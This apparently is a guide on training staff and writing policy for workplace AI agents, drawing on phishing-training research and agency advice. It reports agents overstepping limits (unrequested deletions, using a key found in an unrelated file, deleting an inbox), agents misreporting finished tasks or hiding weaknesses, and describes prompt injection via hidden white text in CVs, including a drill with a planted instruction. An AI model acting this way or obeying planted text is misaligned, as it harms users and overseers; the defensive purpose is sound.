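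Even with good records, the choice of statistical method can reverse the answer. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns among 19,341 university staff. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so there was no untrained group of clickers to compare them with. Clicking and seeing the page appeared to lower a person's chance of clicking on the next email by 8.8 percentage points under one standard method, and to raise it by 11.6 points under another. The first result comes from a known bias in short series of data, and the second mostly reflects that some people click more than others. After correcting for both problems, the paper estimates that clicking and seeing the page raised the chance by 1.4 to 7.1 points.

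They also found that this effect nearly disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or a simple rule of thumb and clearly asked people to report such emails. This is a useful hint for training writers, but each page was paired with a particular email, so the emails may explain part of the difference.

Two other differences between the studies may reflect real effects of training. Tóth and colleagues made the course compulsory, but the 2021 company did not. The 2024 emails came a few weeks apart, whereas the 2021 ones were spread over 15 months, long enough for a reminder to wear off. Frequent reminders probably help somewhat, and the best-controlled estimate of the whole programme's benefit appears to be one or two percentage points.

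### What carries over to agents

People can learn to spot the signs of a phishing email, but the recruitment coordinator never sees the paragraph hidden in a CV. Li and colleagues describe people shifting from asking themselves "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?"

People also learn from consistent feedback, which agents don't give. Clicking a link in a simulated phishing email always leads to the same page, but a coordinator who handles two agent runs the same way may get a good result from one and a bad result from the other.

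Interest in training pages about agents will probably be low too, since a busy coordinator has no more time to read about agents than about email. Training about agents probably also risks reassuring people, as the training page reassured some employees in 2021 and the warnings reassured some participants in the agent study.

The finding that content adds nothing may not apply to guidance on AI agents. Most of the people interviewed for the 2024 study could already list the signs of phishing after years of being told about them. Many office staff may never have heard that a CV can contain instructions for an agent, or that their agent can send email without showing them the message. Telling them could help, even if repeated reminders would do little.

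Reporting carries over best to work with AI agents, because people can do it even if they didn't spot the trick in advance. The company in the 2021 study gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they kept using it for the whole 15 months. About 10% of reports arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. About two thirds of the reports were correct, and an automated check sorted them so that the IT department had to look at only one or two a day. A report that an agent wrote to a stranger may similarly give the company time to protect the agent's other users.

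### Help at the moment of need

The 2021 study also tested warnings on the emails themselves. Staff who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times. Those who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, and those who saw a longer one that included reasons clicked 1,289 times. Both versions cut clicks by about two thirds, far more than any training page did, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

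The test conditions favored the warnings, because they appeared only on the imitation emails. In ordinary use, some would appear on legitimate messages, and people would learn to ignore them. An agent that flagged every email to a new address would have the same problem in recruitment, where every candidate's address is new.

Training can also happen at the moment of risk. In *TrainShield*, Pizzenti, Verna and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that looks for suspicious web pages and for sensitive data, such as card numbers, that someone is about to submit. It interrupts the user with a multiple-choice question written by a language model for that situation. It then explains why it interrupted them, what could have happened and how to avoid it next time.

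Eighteen testers used it for about two weeks and then filled in a questionnaire. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave it an average of 4.2 both for making them more aware of risks and for being better than traditional training. They rated the relevance and clarity of the questions lower, at 3.8, and some said a question had little to do with what they had been doing. The testers worked at a company or in the researchers' own university department, and there was no comparison group. The only evidence of learning is what the testers said about themselves, which the researchers acknowledge can't show whether anyone's behaviour changed.

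In the 2024 phishing study, training the next day worked as well as training on the spot, which is a reason not to expect much from timing alone. TrainShield's more dependable benefit may be the interruption, which blocks text containing a card number until the user deletes the number or insists on sending it. But TrainShield monitors what a person types into a browser, so it would not detect an agent collecting the same number from a connected mailbox.

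### Should people learn about AI attacks or learn when to ask for help?

Gartner's analysts want more training of a different kind. Richard Addiscott argues in the Computer Weekly article *How GenAI is breaking traditional cyber security awareness tactics* that employers' programmes must include education about the risks of AI and realistic simulated attacks, including fake audio and video of real people. He also advises employers to keep the content up to date, make reporting easy and reward it, and accept that checking an unusual request will sometimes slow work down.

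The best argument for this kind of teaching is that staff make some decisions software can't make for them, such as whether to put an applicant's medical details into a personal chatbot on their own phone, and to decide well they need to know what happens to the data. The disappointing trials are weak evidence against it, because they tested whether people could spot bad emails after years of advice on spotting them. The interactive training at UC San Diego Health also gives some reason to prefer exercises to web pages. But the surveys Addiscott cites show that the threat is growing, not that simulations reduce it. The one trial of rewards for reporting, which offered boxes of chocolates, found no effect.

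Zeltser, in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools*, thinks that adding "be careful with AI" to the curriculum would repeat an old mistake. People can't stay suspicious of a tool they use all day, particularly one that is usually right. Zeltser would teach them when to stop and contact the security team, such as when an AI tool suggests going round a normal procedure. Zeltser also recommends confirmation steps that an agent can't bypass, better records of what AI tools suggested, and exercises that measure whether staff report strange behaviour.

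The phishing research supports Zeltser's point about attention. One person interviewed for the 2024 study knew the warning signs but still fell for the emails, saying that opening a message and clicking its link was "just my way of working". People kept using the reporting button steadily, which suggests that they can keep up a simple, specific action for much longer than they can stay alert.

Zeltser's advice has a weakness too, since people can only escalate what they notice. Most participants in the agent study missed most attacks, and telling them to report anything abnormal would not have helped when they saw nothing abnormal. Staff therefore need warning signs they can easily see on the screen, such as an unfamiliar address on an outgoing message. They also need some of the education Gartner wants, since someone who doesn't know that an agent can be misled has little reason to think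 a strange address matters. A short lesson on how agents go wrong, followed by repeated practice in stopping and reporting, would combine the stronger parts of Gartner's and Zeltser's advice.

### A practice exercise

Li and colleagues suggest a "security flight simulator", in which people can see an agent fail without real damage. An employer could run a simple version in about an hour.

Suppose 12 recruitment staff take part. An administrator creates a test mailbox with ten invented applications and an empty spreadsheet. The test account has no connection to real systems, and its outgoing mail is never delivered. One CV contains a hidden instruction for any AI system to write "recommended by the panel" beside that candidate's name. Another applicant has led only volunteers, so that staff can also see the agent's answers vary when nobody is trying to mislead it. The organiser tells everyone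 beforehand that this is a drill and that something in the mailbox may mislead the agent. The 2024 researchers suggest announced drills for phishing as well, instead of tests designed to catch people out.

Each person gives the agent the same request three times, starting with a clean spreadsheet each time, and saves the results, for a total of 36 runs. If the hidden sentence works in 20% of them, the false recommendation will appear about seven times, but each person has a 51% chance of never seeing it. About half the group will therefore believe their agent is sound until they compare spreadsheets with a colleague.

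The exercise may fail because the best current models resist most attacks. A rough estimate from Gray Swan's figures is that a single attack succeeds against them about 0.16% of the time, which would give only a 6% chance of even one success in 36 runs. The organiser should test the sentence first and, if it doesn't work, use recorded runs or a scripted imitation of an agent. The organiser should also tell staff that the failure was staged, or they may think their own product fails one time in five.

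The group can start the discussion by checking whether any of the agent's reports mentioned the hidden sentence, and then open the CV and select all the text to reveal it. Each person then sends the security team a practice report saying what the agent did and which files it had open. Finally, the administrator removes the agent's permission to write in the notes column, and everyone runs the task again. The sentence is still in the CV, but the agent can no longer put the recommendation in that column.

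That last step also guards against false confidence. Someone who finds a hidden sentence when they know one is there may expect to find the next one too. Nobody has yet tested whether an exercise like this changes what people do at work, so an employer that runs it should measure the results.

### How many people does a fair test need?

Suppose staff wrongly approve 20% of unsafe requests, and an employer hopes training will reduce this to 15%. It randomly gives half of the staff the training now and the other half the same training three months later, and tests everyone in between with the same mix of safe and unsafe requests. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

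*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is 0.20 and *p*₂ is 0.15. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that useless training would appear to have an effect one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. The result is 7.84 × 0.2875 ÷ 0.0025, or roughly 900 people per group.

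Ho and colleagues did a similar calculation before their trial and got 2,095 people per group. They also wanted to detect a five-point difference, but they set power at 90% and allowed for failure rates as high as 50%, where chance variation is greatest.

Few employers have 1,800 people to test. With 100 in each group, a test could reliably detect only a fall from 20% to about 7%. The phishing training at UC San Diego Health helped by only 1.7 points. If training for agents has an equally small effect, an employer would need about 8,400 people per group to detect it. A small company that sees no difference has therefore learned very little, and a large improvement among 30 people may be due to chance.

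Testing each person several times reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because careless people tend to be careless repeatedly. If each person answers ten unsafe requests and their answers are moderately alike (a correlation of 0.2), the test needs about 250 people per group instead of 900, so 90 people would not be enough.

Unsafe approvals are also only part of the result. The figures below are invented.

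| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 20% | 15% |
| Legitimate requests refused | 4% | 9% |
| Typical time before someone reports a strange run | 50 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Course completed | Not applicable | 97% |

If one request in 100 is unsafe, the training prevents one unsafe action and causes about 100 wrongful refusals in every 2,000 requests. That may be acceptable for emails that contain applicants' medical details, but for spreadsheet rows it would waste time and encourage people to switch approval requests off. The faster reporting could matter more than the better refusals, because planted text that works on one coordinator's agent may also be in a colleague's inbox. The employer can measure reporting speed by timing reports in the practice exercise, and should also count false reports.

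Course completion rates are the easiest figure to collect but the least informative about behaviour. At UC San Diego Health, about 84% of staff were up to date with their annual security course when simulated phishing emails arrived. Staff who had taken the course in the past month fell for the emails about as often as those who were overdue.

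## What should staff be told to do?

Staff are better at repeating a simple action than at staying alert, so instructions about agents should be few, and each should describe an action. These eight follow the five decisions and fit on one page. Some people will forget an instruction, so the last column gives a control that an administrator can set up in advance.

| Decision | What to tell staff | Why | What still holds if they forget |
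|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "Before you hand over a task, write down the worst thing the agent could do. If you couldn't undo it the same day, do that step yourself." | An agent that usually works can still fail, and nobody can unsend an email. | The agent has no permission to send, pay or permanently delete. |
| Access | "Use the agent the company provides. Give it a folder made for this task, never your whole mailbox or drive, and disconnect it afterwards." | The agent can read everything you connect, whatever you asked it to look at. | The agent's own account can open only that folder, and it expires. |
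| Material: the request | "State the result you want, what the agent must leave alone, and what it should do when it isn't sure." | In tests, agents did more that nobody had asked for when the request didn't state its limits. | An allow list permits only the actions the task needs. |
| Material: the files | "If the agent will read anything from outside the company, keep confidential files out of that run. If the outside material is itself confidential, use an agent that can't send anything." | Text planted in one file can make the agent pass on the others. | Software blocks email, web access and calendar invitations for that agent. |
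| Approval | "Before you approve, read the full address and work out what will be different afterwards. If you can't tell, refuse." | A harmful request can look routine. | Messages stay as drafts until a person sends them. |
| Stopping and reporting: the check | "When the run ends, look at the record of actions before you read the summary. Count what went in and what came out." | The model writes the summary and may leave things out. | Software compares the files opened with the rows added. |
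| Stopping and reporting: the stop | "Stop the run if the agent opens a file, site or account the task doesn't need, writes to someone who isn't on your list, or asks for extra access." | You don't need to know why it happened, and the agent may go on acting while you wonder. | Software refuses anything off the allow list and caps the number of messages. |
| Stopping and reporting: the report | "Call this number within ten minutes, even if you caused the problem or aren't sure there is one. Leave the run open." | The same planted text may be in a colleague's inbox. | Logs alert administrators, who can switch the agent off for everyone. |

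The first instruction is about the worst outcome because few people can estimate how likely a failure is. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports similar advice for organisations to consider what might go wrong and whether the job needs AI at all. The same-day limit is arbitrary, but it gives everyone the same test. The instruction's weakness is that people can only write down what they can imagine. Andrew, whose agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, would probably have written "books the wrong class", because he didn't know the system would let the agent remove other people.

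The second instruction uses the word "disconnect" because switching an agent off may not remove its access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that changing an app's permission doesn't revoke access the user has already granted. Microsoft's agent has a switch that pauses a connection and a separate option that removes it. The instruction also names the company's agent because the NCSC has warned staff that using unapproved AI services can cause their employer real problems, according to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*.

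Staff may find the instruction about outside material the hardest to apply. In a simple version that David C passes on from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, an agent that reads someone's text should have no more power than that person. Staff can ask, "Would I let the person who wrote this do it?" The coordinator might let an applicant fill in one row of a form, but wouldn't let them read the other applications or send email from the company's account.

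### Wording that names a trigger and an action

"Be careful with AI" describes a state of mind, so no one, not even the employee, can tell whether they have followed it. "Always verify the output" is more specific, but no one will do it every time, since checking 34 applications in full means doing the job again. Zeltser cites a large survey in which 66% of respondents relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

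Published guidance often mixes instructions staff can check with vague ones. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* tells users to monitor the agent for "suspicious actions", but later asks whether the agent is opening files or websites they didn't mention, which they can see on the screen. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, written for the university's own staff, warns that wider access makes it more important "to stay alert". It also says that financial records, passwords and personal data should not be in a folder the agent can reach, which anyone can check by opening the folder.

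| Weak wording | What goes wrong | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Be careful with AI" | Nobody knows what to do differently | "Connect a folder, not your account" |
| "Always verify the output" | It takes as long as the task, so people skip it | "Count the rows, then open every CV you are about to act on" |
| "Watch for suspicious behaviour" | Staff don't know what is normal for an agent | "Stop if it opens a site you didn't name" |
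| "Keep a human in the loop" | Someone who clicks "allow" 40 times without reading is in the loop | "Press Send yourself" |
| "Use AI only for low-risk tasks" | Booking a gym class sounds low-risk | "If you couldn't undo the worst result today, do that step yourself" |

A good trigger for stopping an agent is visible on the screen, wastes little time when it is a false alarm, and suits the task. An agent researching salaries will open dozens of sites that staff didn't name, and staff who had to stop it each time would soon ignore the rule. For research, "stop if it tries to sign in anywhere" would work better. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* has a trigger that suits almost any browsing task, which is to stop if the agent opens the wrong account or page.

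Triggers need to cover what the agent reads as well as what it does. Yan distinguishes action overreach, such as calling the airport unasked, from data overreach, such as reading bank activity to help with a trip budget. People may overlook data overreach because it changes nothing.

### How to phrase an instruction when results vary

Instructions should tell staff how to respond to what the agent does, not predict what it will do. "If a message goes out that you didn't approve, stop and report it" applies however the agent is set up. "The agent will ask you before it sends anything" may become false when someone changes a setting. It can also be false for scheduled tasks. Microsoft says its agent may collect approvals while the user sets up the task, so that later runs can go ahead unattended.

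Instructions also shouldn't lapse as people gain experience. A coordinator told to "check the addresses until you are confident" may stop after 30 good runs, when the agent could still be failing on nearly one run in ten. A better instruction is "Check the address on every invitation, including when the last run went well", because it doesn't depend on how the agent has behaved so far.

The wording of a request to the agent matters too. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave coding agents harmless tasks and recorded what the agents did beyond them, such as deleting unrelated files or changing settings the user had never mentioned. They tested four agent products in 500 scenarios, for about 7,500 runs, and prepared versions of the tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*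 reports that removing that statement raised the rate of unrequested actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0.0% to 17.1%.

Qu and colleagues see this as a problem for testing agents, because an agent that follows a stated limit hasn't shown that it can work out the limit itself. For the coordinator, it means that one extra sentence may prevent a good deal of overreach. The sentence has to name the limit, because the agent may not infer it from the task. However, the researchers tested programming tasks rather than office work, and a rate of 0.0% in a test doesn't rule out a small rate in use.

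Staff don't need to learn a formal style for instructing agents. *ScopeBench* (2026), a pilot study of agents on security-testing tasks, gave agents the same limits either as a short casual message or as a formal brief with headed sections. The rates at which agents broke the limits did not differ significantly.

Limits work better when they rule out an effect rather than a method, as in "Don't contact any candidate in any way." The request should also tell the agent what to do with unclear cases so that it handles them consistently. Microsoft's agent sometimes asks the user a clarifying question and offers a "Skip" button. Staff should answer, because skipping the question leaves the choice to the model.

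Microsoft gives "Email Sarah about the Q2 review tomorrow at 2pm" as a better request than "Send that email." It is better, but if the company has two Sarahs, the model still has to choose between them unless the request includes a full email address. Specific requests may also help against attacks. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns that "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the agent. OpenAI gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because almost any planted instruction fits a request that broad.

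In a long run, the agent may lose the limits altogether, as Yue's did. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* summarises the NCSC's advice to repeat critical instructions during long tasks and not to "rely on prompting alone". The coordinator can repeat them by splitting a large batch of applications into several shorter runs, each with the full request.

### The recruitment task from start to finish

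The coordinator has the same 34 applications for the warehouse supervisor's job and now follows the instructions.

The coordinator starts by writing down what could go wrong. An error in a row takes a minute to fix. If the agent leaves out a qualified candidate, that person can still get an interview if someone notices in time. An email that sends other people's applications to a stranger cannot be undone. The coordinator therefore has the agent do the reading and typing, but personally sends the emails and decides whom to invite.

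The employer has a second reason to keep that decision with a person. Microsoft's *Application card* for its agent tells users to avoid uses that could affect someone's access to employment. The card's later list of good practices recommends only caution and a way for the people affected to understand and appeal the decision. A coordinator who decided from a table of facts could explain the decision to a rejected applicant.

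Next, the coordinator saves the 34 CVs in a new folder with an empty spreadsheet. In Anthropic's product, the coordinator can connect only that folder and leave the mailbox unconnected. Microsoft's agent can use whatever the coordinator's account can open, so the coordinator would need an administrator to provide an account with narrower access. The CVs are both outside material and confidential, so the agent must have no way to send anything. An administrator has switched off the agent's web access and outgoing messages.

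The request reads:

> Read the 34 CVs in the folder "Warehouse supervisor". For each one, add a row to the spreadsheet with the applicant's name, their months of paid supervisory experience, and the sentence in the CV that shows it. If the experience was unpaid or the dates are missing, write "unclear" and leave the decision to me. If you can't open a CV, write "not read". Don't open any other file, don't use the web, and don't contact anyone in any way.

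The coordinator also wants to know what other warehouses pay supervisors. The agent needs the web for that, so the coordinator asks in a separate run with no folder connected.

After 18 rows, the agent asks for permission to open a website to verify an applicant's forklift certificate. The coordinator should refuse and then cancel the whole run, because refusing alone would keep the agent off the site but leave it working with whatever prompted the request. The request may be harmless, since plenty of applicants link to a certificate, but the coordinator asked for no web access and doesn't have to work out why the agent requested it.

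Staff need to know in advance which button stops the agent. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* describes two buttons. One stops the agent's web browsing, but the agent may then continue with a different browser or tool. The other, in the agent's text box, cancels the task.

The coordinator doesn't ask the agent to explain itself, because the model would only generate a plausible account. The coordinator leaves the conversation open, calls the security team, and gives them the time, the name of the last CV and the address of the website. The team opens the CV, selects all the text, finds a paragraph in white, and searches other mailboxes for the same paragraph. Even if they had found only an ordinary link, the coordinator would have been right to call, and the call would have taken about ten minutes.

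The coordinator takes that CV out of the folder, reads it personally and finds that the applicant has one year's experience. They then clear the spreadsheet and start a new run, because the agent may have opened several CVs before it wrote any rows, and the planted paragraph would have stayed in its context.

After the second run, the record lists 33 files, matching the spreadsheet's 33 rows. Eleven applicants have at least two years' experience, two are "unclear", and 20 have less. The coordinator opens the 11 CVs and the two unclear ones, then reads the quoted sentences for the other 20.

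Opening five of those 20 CVs at random would be a weaker check, because if the agent had misjudged two of the 20, the sample would include at least one of them only about 45% of the time. The quoted sentences aren't proof, since the model chose them and could have overlooked an earlier job, but they let the coordinator compare each figure with some evidence in a few minutes.

One of the unclear applicants is the volunteer leader. The coordinator decides that leading volunteers counts and notes the decision so that the next such applicant gets the same answer. That makes 12 interviews. The coordinator replies to each applicant's original email with a standard text and a time, so there is no address to copy incorrectly. Then the coordinator disconnects the folder.

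This is slower than the first version of the task, in which the coordinator opened no applications. The coordinator has now opened 14 CVs and sent 12 emails, but did not have to open 20 CVs or type 33 rows. With only ten applications, the preparation would probably have taken longer than the work it saved.

### What changes for developers and managers

The *Cyber roundup* from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, recommends that training on agents should depend on a person's role. The decisions are the same in every role, but the wording of the training has to change.

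| Decision | Software developer | Manager who approves other people's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Ask for a change you can throw away, in a separate copy of the code." | "Get the worst outcome in writing from the person who wants the agent." |
| Access | "Run it in a sandbox that has the project in it and no passwords or keys." | "Approve a list of apps, the actions allowed in each, and an end date." |
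| Material | "Name the folders it may change. Tell it not to delete, move or reconfigure anything else." | "Ask who can put text in front of this agent. If the public can, it must not be able to send." |
| Approval | "Let the automatic reviewer check routine commands. Read anything that touches live data yourself." | "Find out which approvals the owner has given in advance." |
| Stopping and reporting | "Stop if it uses a key you didn't give it or tries a blocked action another way. Cancel the key, then report." | "Watch the owner switch the agent off before you approve it." |

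A developer's agent can usually run any command on the computer, so telling it to work in one folder is not enough to contain it. The agent at PocketOS used a key it had found in an unrelated file. A developer can search the project for keys before starting, and the company can reduce the need for keys. Turner reports that the NCSC suggests having separate software add the credential to each request, so that the agent never sees it.

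Developers should also rely less on their own approvals. The automatic reviewer in Anthropic's trial blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers refused, so a developer who insists on approving each command by hand is probably less safe. The choice of product also matters. In their tests, Qu and colleagues found substantially more unrequested actions in three agents with permissive designs than in OpenHands, which asks before it continues.

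Unlike the coordinator, developers have a reliable list of every file that changed, which they can compare with the folders they named. To check the code itself, they should write at least one test for a case the agent's own checks didn't cover, such as the refund in the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

The manager sees only a proposal, not the agent's runs, and the proposal may describe approval settings as if they limited access. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security and compliance for plugins and apps* describes separate settings for who can use an app, what the app can do, and when the agent asks first. If the manager has tightened only the third, the agent can still do everything it could before, and people will just get more requests. OpenAI also notes that restricting an app's direct actions doesn't necessarily cover data the app has already synchronised.

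The NCSC's interim advice is that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent, which may mean cutting its network access as well as stopping the program. Watching someone switch the agent off takes a few minutes and often shows who is in charge of it. The NCSC also suggests running experiments in office hours before allowing overnight or weekend work, and a manager can require this for the first month.

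### How this compares with official advice

The eight instructions agree with most of the Australian Signals Directorate's August 2026 advice to individuals. But the Directorate advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out the recruitment task because CVs are sensitive. This stricter advice makes sense for people at home, who have no administrator to switch off email for them. An employer has a better case for allowing more than the Directorate does if it can enforce such limits. Otherwise, it should follow the Directorate's advice.

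Another Australian body, the National AI Centre, offers a rule that suits recruitment well. Its *When AI agents interact* advises anyone whose agent deals with anonymous people to assume the agent might be attacked and to limit its access inside the organisation.

Anthropic's guidance is the closest to the eight instructions. It recommends a dedicated working folder with backups, manual approval where mistakes would be hard to undo, and no scheduled tasks that send messages or make purchases. Anthropic also acknowledges that users "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command". Its browser guidance, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, is more restrictive. It strongly advises against using the browser agent on sites that contain other people's personal information, which would cover most online recruitment systems.

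OpenAI gives the most detailed advice on approvals. Its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* has included a list of what to check before confirming an action: the website, the recipient, the item or date, any change in price or account, and the action itself. The shorter instruction to read the address and work out the effect omits some of these checks, but a busy person is more likely to follow it. Microsoft asks users to verify recipients and content, and its *Copilot Cowork common questions* mentions a "Show parameters" button that displays an action's technical details, which may help when the preview gives only a name.

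Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the browser agent may report a task as finished when it isn't. Google's agent for longer tasks has a panel that shows the files it read or changed. Both support checking the record of what an agent did before reading its summary. But Google also tells users that actively supervising the agent is the most important protection against risk. ICAEW's article likewise reports the view that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers as agents become more capable.

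This has some merit, because a capable agent may find a gap in a barrier that nobody knew about, as the gym's did. But the experiments are discouraging, and most people in the study by Li and colleagues missed most attacks. Supervision is worth asking for, but a company that treats it as the main protection is relying on something people do badly. Microsoft, Anthropic and Google also tell users that they are responsible for what the agent does, but this doesn't make users better at noticing attacks.

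### Which instructions rest on experiments?

Only one of the eight instructions has had something close to a direct test. For five others, researchers have measured either the problem or a similar remedy in another setting, but the wording rests on judgement. The remaining two rest on judgement alone.

| Instruction | What researchers have measured | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State the limits in the request | Unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when one coding agent had no such statement | Experiment, on programming tasks |
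| Read the address and the effect | People approved 55% of unsafe requests with a short description and 24% when the request stated the effect | Experiment on the request, judgement on the instruction |
| Check the record before the summary | Reports misled in 80% of incomplete file reviews | Experiment on the problem, judgement on the remedy |
| Give a folder, not an account | People shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they thought the task needed it | Experiment on the problem; the limit itself works by design |
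| Keep outside and confidential material apart | Planted text worked at least sometimes on all 13 models in a competition | Experiment on the problem, judgement on the remedy |
| Report at once | About 10% of staff reports of test phishing emails arrived within five minutes | Field study of email, not agents |
| Choose tasks by the worst outcome | Nothing directly | Judgement, from incidents |
| Stop on named triggers | Nothing directly | Judgement |

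Whether staff report problems depends most on how their employer behaves, since they won't report their own mistakes if the last person who did got into trouble. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the NCSC wants employees to feel able to discuss security issues openly. Managers can help by thanking people for false alarms.

If staff will remember only two of the eight, the folder and the phone call are probably the best choices. The folder limits the damage even when nobody notices anything wrong, and the phone call can protect colleagues who use the same agent.

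## What must the organisation's policy settle?

The eight instructions for staff depend on someone having already chosen the product, created an account that opens only one folder, blocked outgoing messages and found a person to answer the phone. An organisation's policy has to settle who does these things. The closest thing to an official model is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

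### What the six agencies advise

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups.

| Risk | What can go wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs | A calendar assistant can read everyone's meetings as well as its user's |
| Design and configuration | Somebody set the system up carelessly | Software checks permissions once, at the start, and still relies on the answer after an attacker takes over a connected tool |
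| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways its developers didn't expect | An agent hides a security weakness it has found |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools pass on one another's errors | One agent invents a result after a partial failure, and the next accepts it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents share the work of approving payments, and their separate logs don't show which one went wrong |

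The agencies advise widening an agent's access in stages and testing it continuously, which may lead an organisation to restrict the agent again. They set no threshold for moving up a stage, so the policy must set one. For example, a company might let the recruitment agent write to the live spreadsheet only after someone has checked 300 of the agent's rows and found no serious error. If errors are independent, that result rules out a serious error rate much above 1%. At 34 applications a week, the check would take about nine weeks.

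The agencies' most useful point for a policy, illustrated by Yue's deleted inbox, is that system designers or operators should decide which actions need a person's approval, never the agent. The agent would make that decision using the same context that produced the action, so planted text that persuades it to email a stranger may also persuade it that the email is too routine to need approval. The agencies suggest requiring approval for system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

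Automatic reviewers, like those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, only partly fit this advice. People decide which actions go to the reviewer, but a model then decides which of them a person sees. The agencies recommend a second agent to check new tasks against policy, so they evidently don't object to model review as an extra layer. For the actions that matter most, a policy should require every request to go to a person.

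The agencies also tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors and to state in their policies who owns the risk. Their advice on training is a single line, "Upskill the organisation to build AI literacy", and doesn't specify what staff should learn.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

Read strictly, the agencies' restriction to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks rules out the recruitment task, however carefully the coordinator sets it up. But the same document also describes how to protect high-stakes actions, such as by requiring a person's approval as well as agreement between several agents. Its conclusion refers to "beginning with" low-risk tasks and links the caution to immature standards and testing methods. The restriction therefore looks like a starting position that the agencies expect to relax.

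Many organisations already use agents for work they consider higher-risk. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit body that promotes good security practice, surveyed IT and security professionals and found that 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have a person review higher-risk actions. Another 13% reported fully autonomous agents. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of organisations require human approval, 24% require a log entry and only 11% block the action automatically.

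The survey also found that 65% of enterprises had an agent-related incident in the past year. Of those, 61% reported exposed data, 43% disrupted operations and 35% financial losses.

The survey ran online in January 2026 and drew 418 responses. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for it and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The 65% is a share of respondents, who came from organisations of various sizes, and those who had suffered an incident may have been more likely to answer. No respondent reported an incident without material business impact. Security teams normally catch some problems before they do harm, so respondents may have counted only the incidents that caused harm.

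The Cloud Security Alliance had published a different figure five days earlier. Its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) found that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent, and that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Zenity, another company that sells security for AI, commissioned that survey. With 418 responses, chance alone could move a percentage by about five points, so the 18-point gap between the two incident figures probably reflects different questions or different respondents. Both surveys suggest that incidents are common among companies that already use agents and think about their security. Neither figure accounts for how many tasks the agents did, so neither shows how risky a single task is.

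A rule that allows only low-risk work has no effect on an agent nobody knows about. In the Token Security survey, 82% of respondents had discovered agents they didn't know about in the past year, although 68% had been confident that they could see the agents in their systems. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so forgotten ones may keep their access.

A workable compromise is to make the agencies' advice the default and allow written exceptions. The head of recruitment could sign one for the CV task, provided the agent opens only one folder, can't send anything and doesn't decide whom to invite. Both the exception and the access it allows should have end dates.

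### Seven decisions

The table gives one possible set of answers for the recruitment team. Small companies may have one person in several of these roles.

| Question | Who decides | Example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools and tasks are allowed? | The security lead and the head of department | The company's agent may copy facts from CVs into a table. It may not rank or reject anyone. |
| Who may connect accounts? | An administrator | Staff may connect a task folder. Only an administrator may connect a mailbox or a database. |
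| Which actions are blocked outright? | An administrator, in software | The agent can't send messages, pay, permanently delete or change its own permissions. |
| Who answers for what the agent does? | Senior management | The head of recruitment owns the agent. The coordinator answers for each request. |
| What do the logs keep? | The security team and whoever handles data protection | Requests, files opened, tool calls, approvals and the model's version, for a fixed period. |
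| What happens after a model update? | The agent's owner | The agent goes back to its most restricted stage until it passes a test. |
| Who contains and reports an incident? | The security team | Anyone may stop a run. The security team disables the account and informs those affected. |

Approving a product leaves open which tasks it may be used for, so it helps if each approval names one product and one kind of task. The same agent can copy a candidate's experience into a table or recommend rejecting the candidate, and the recommendation affects people far more.

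It makes sense to block actions that nobody in the role needs the agent to take, and to require approval for actions that are sometimes right. The agencies want organisations to stop every agent from changing its own privileges, and from passing them to other agents without a time limit and a record. They also recommend keeping a register of approved agents, having systems refuse any agent that isn't on it, and regularly comparing it with the agents actually running. These checks would find some of the unknown agents in the survey, but not one running on a personal laptop under an employee's own login.

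Model updates need their own rule because an update can change what an agent does with access it already has. A permission that was harmless with an older model may be harmful with a more capable one that finds new ways to use it. The agencies recommend testing how agents behave when their model, tools or access change, and keeping earlier versions so that an organisation can go back to one that behaved well. A company that uses a provider's product may not be able to go back to an earlier version, but it can still limit what the agent is allowed to do.

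The recruitment team could keep 60 old CVs with answers that a person has checked, including difficult ones such as the volunteer leader's. If the updated agent gets all 60 right, an error rate above about 5% is unlikely on CVs like those. Because providers sometimes change a model without announcing it, the test should also run on a schedule. The owner should also use the review to remove any permission the agent hasn't needed since the last review.

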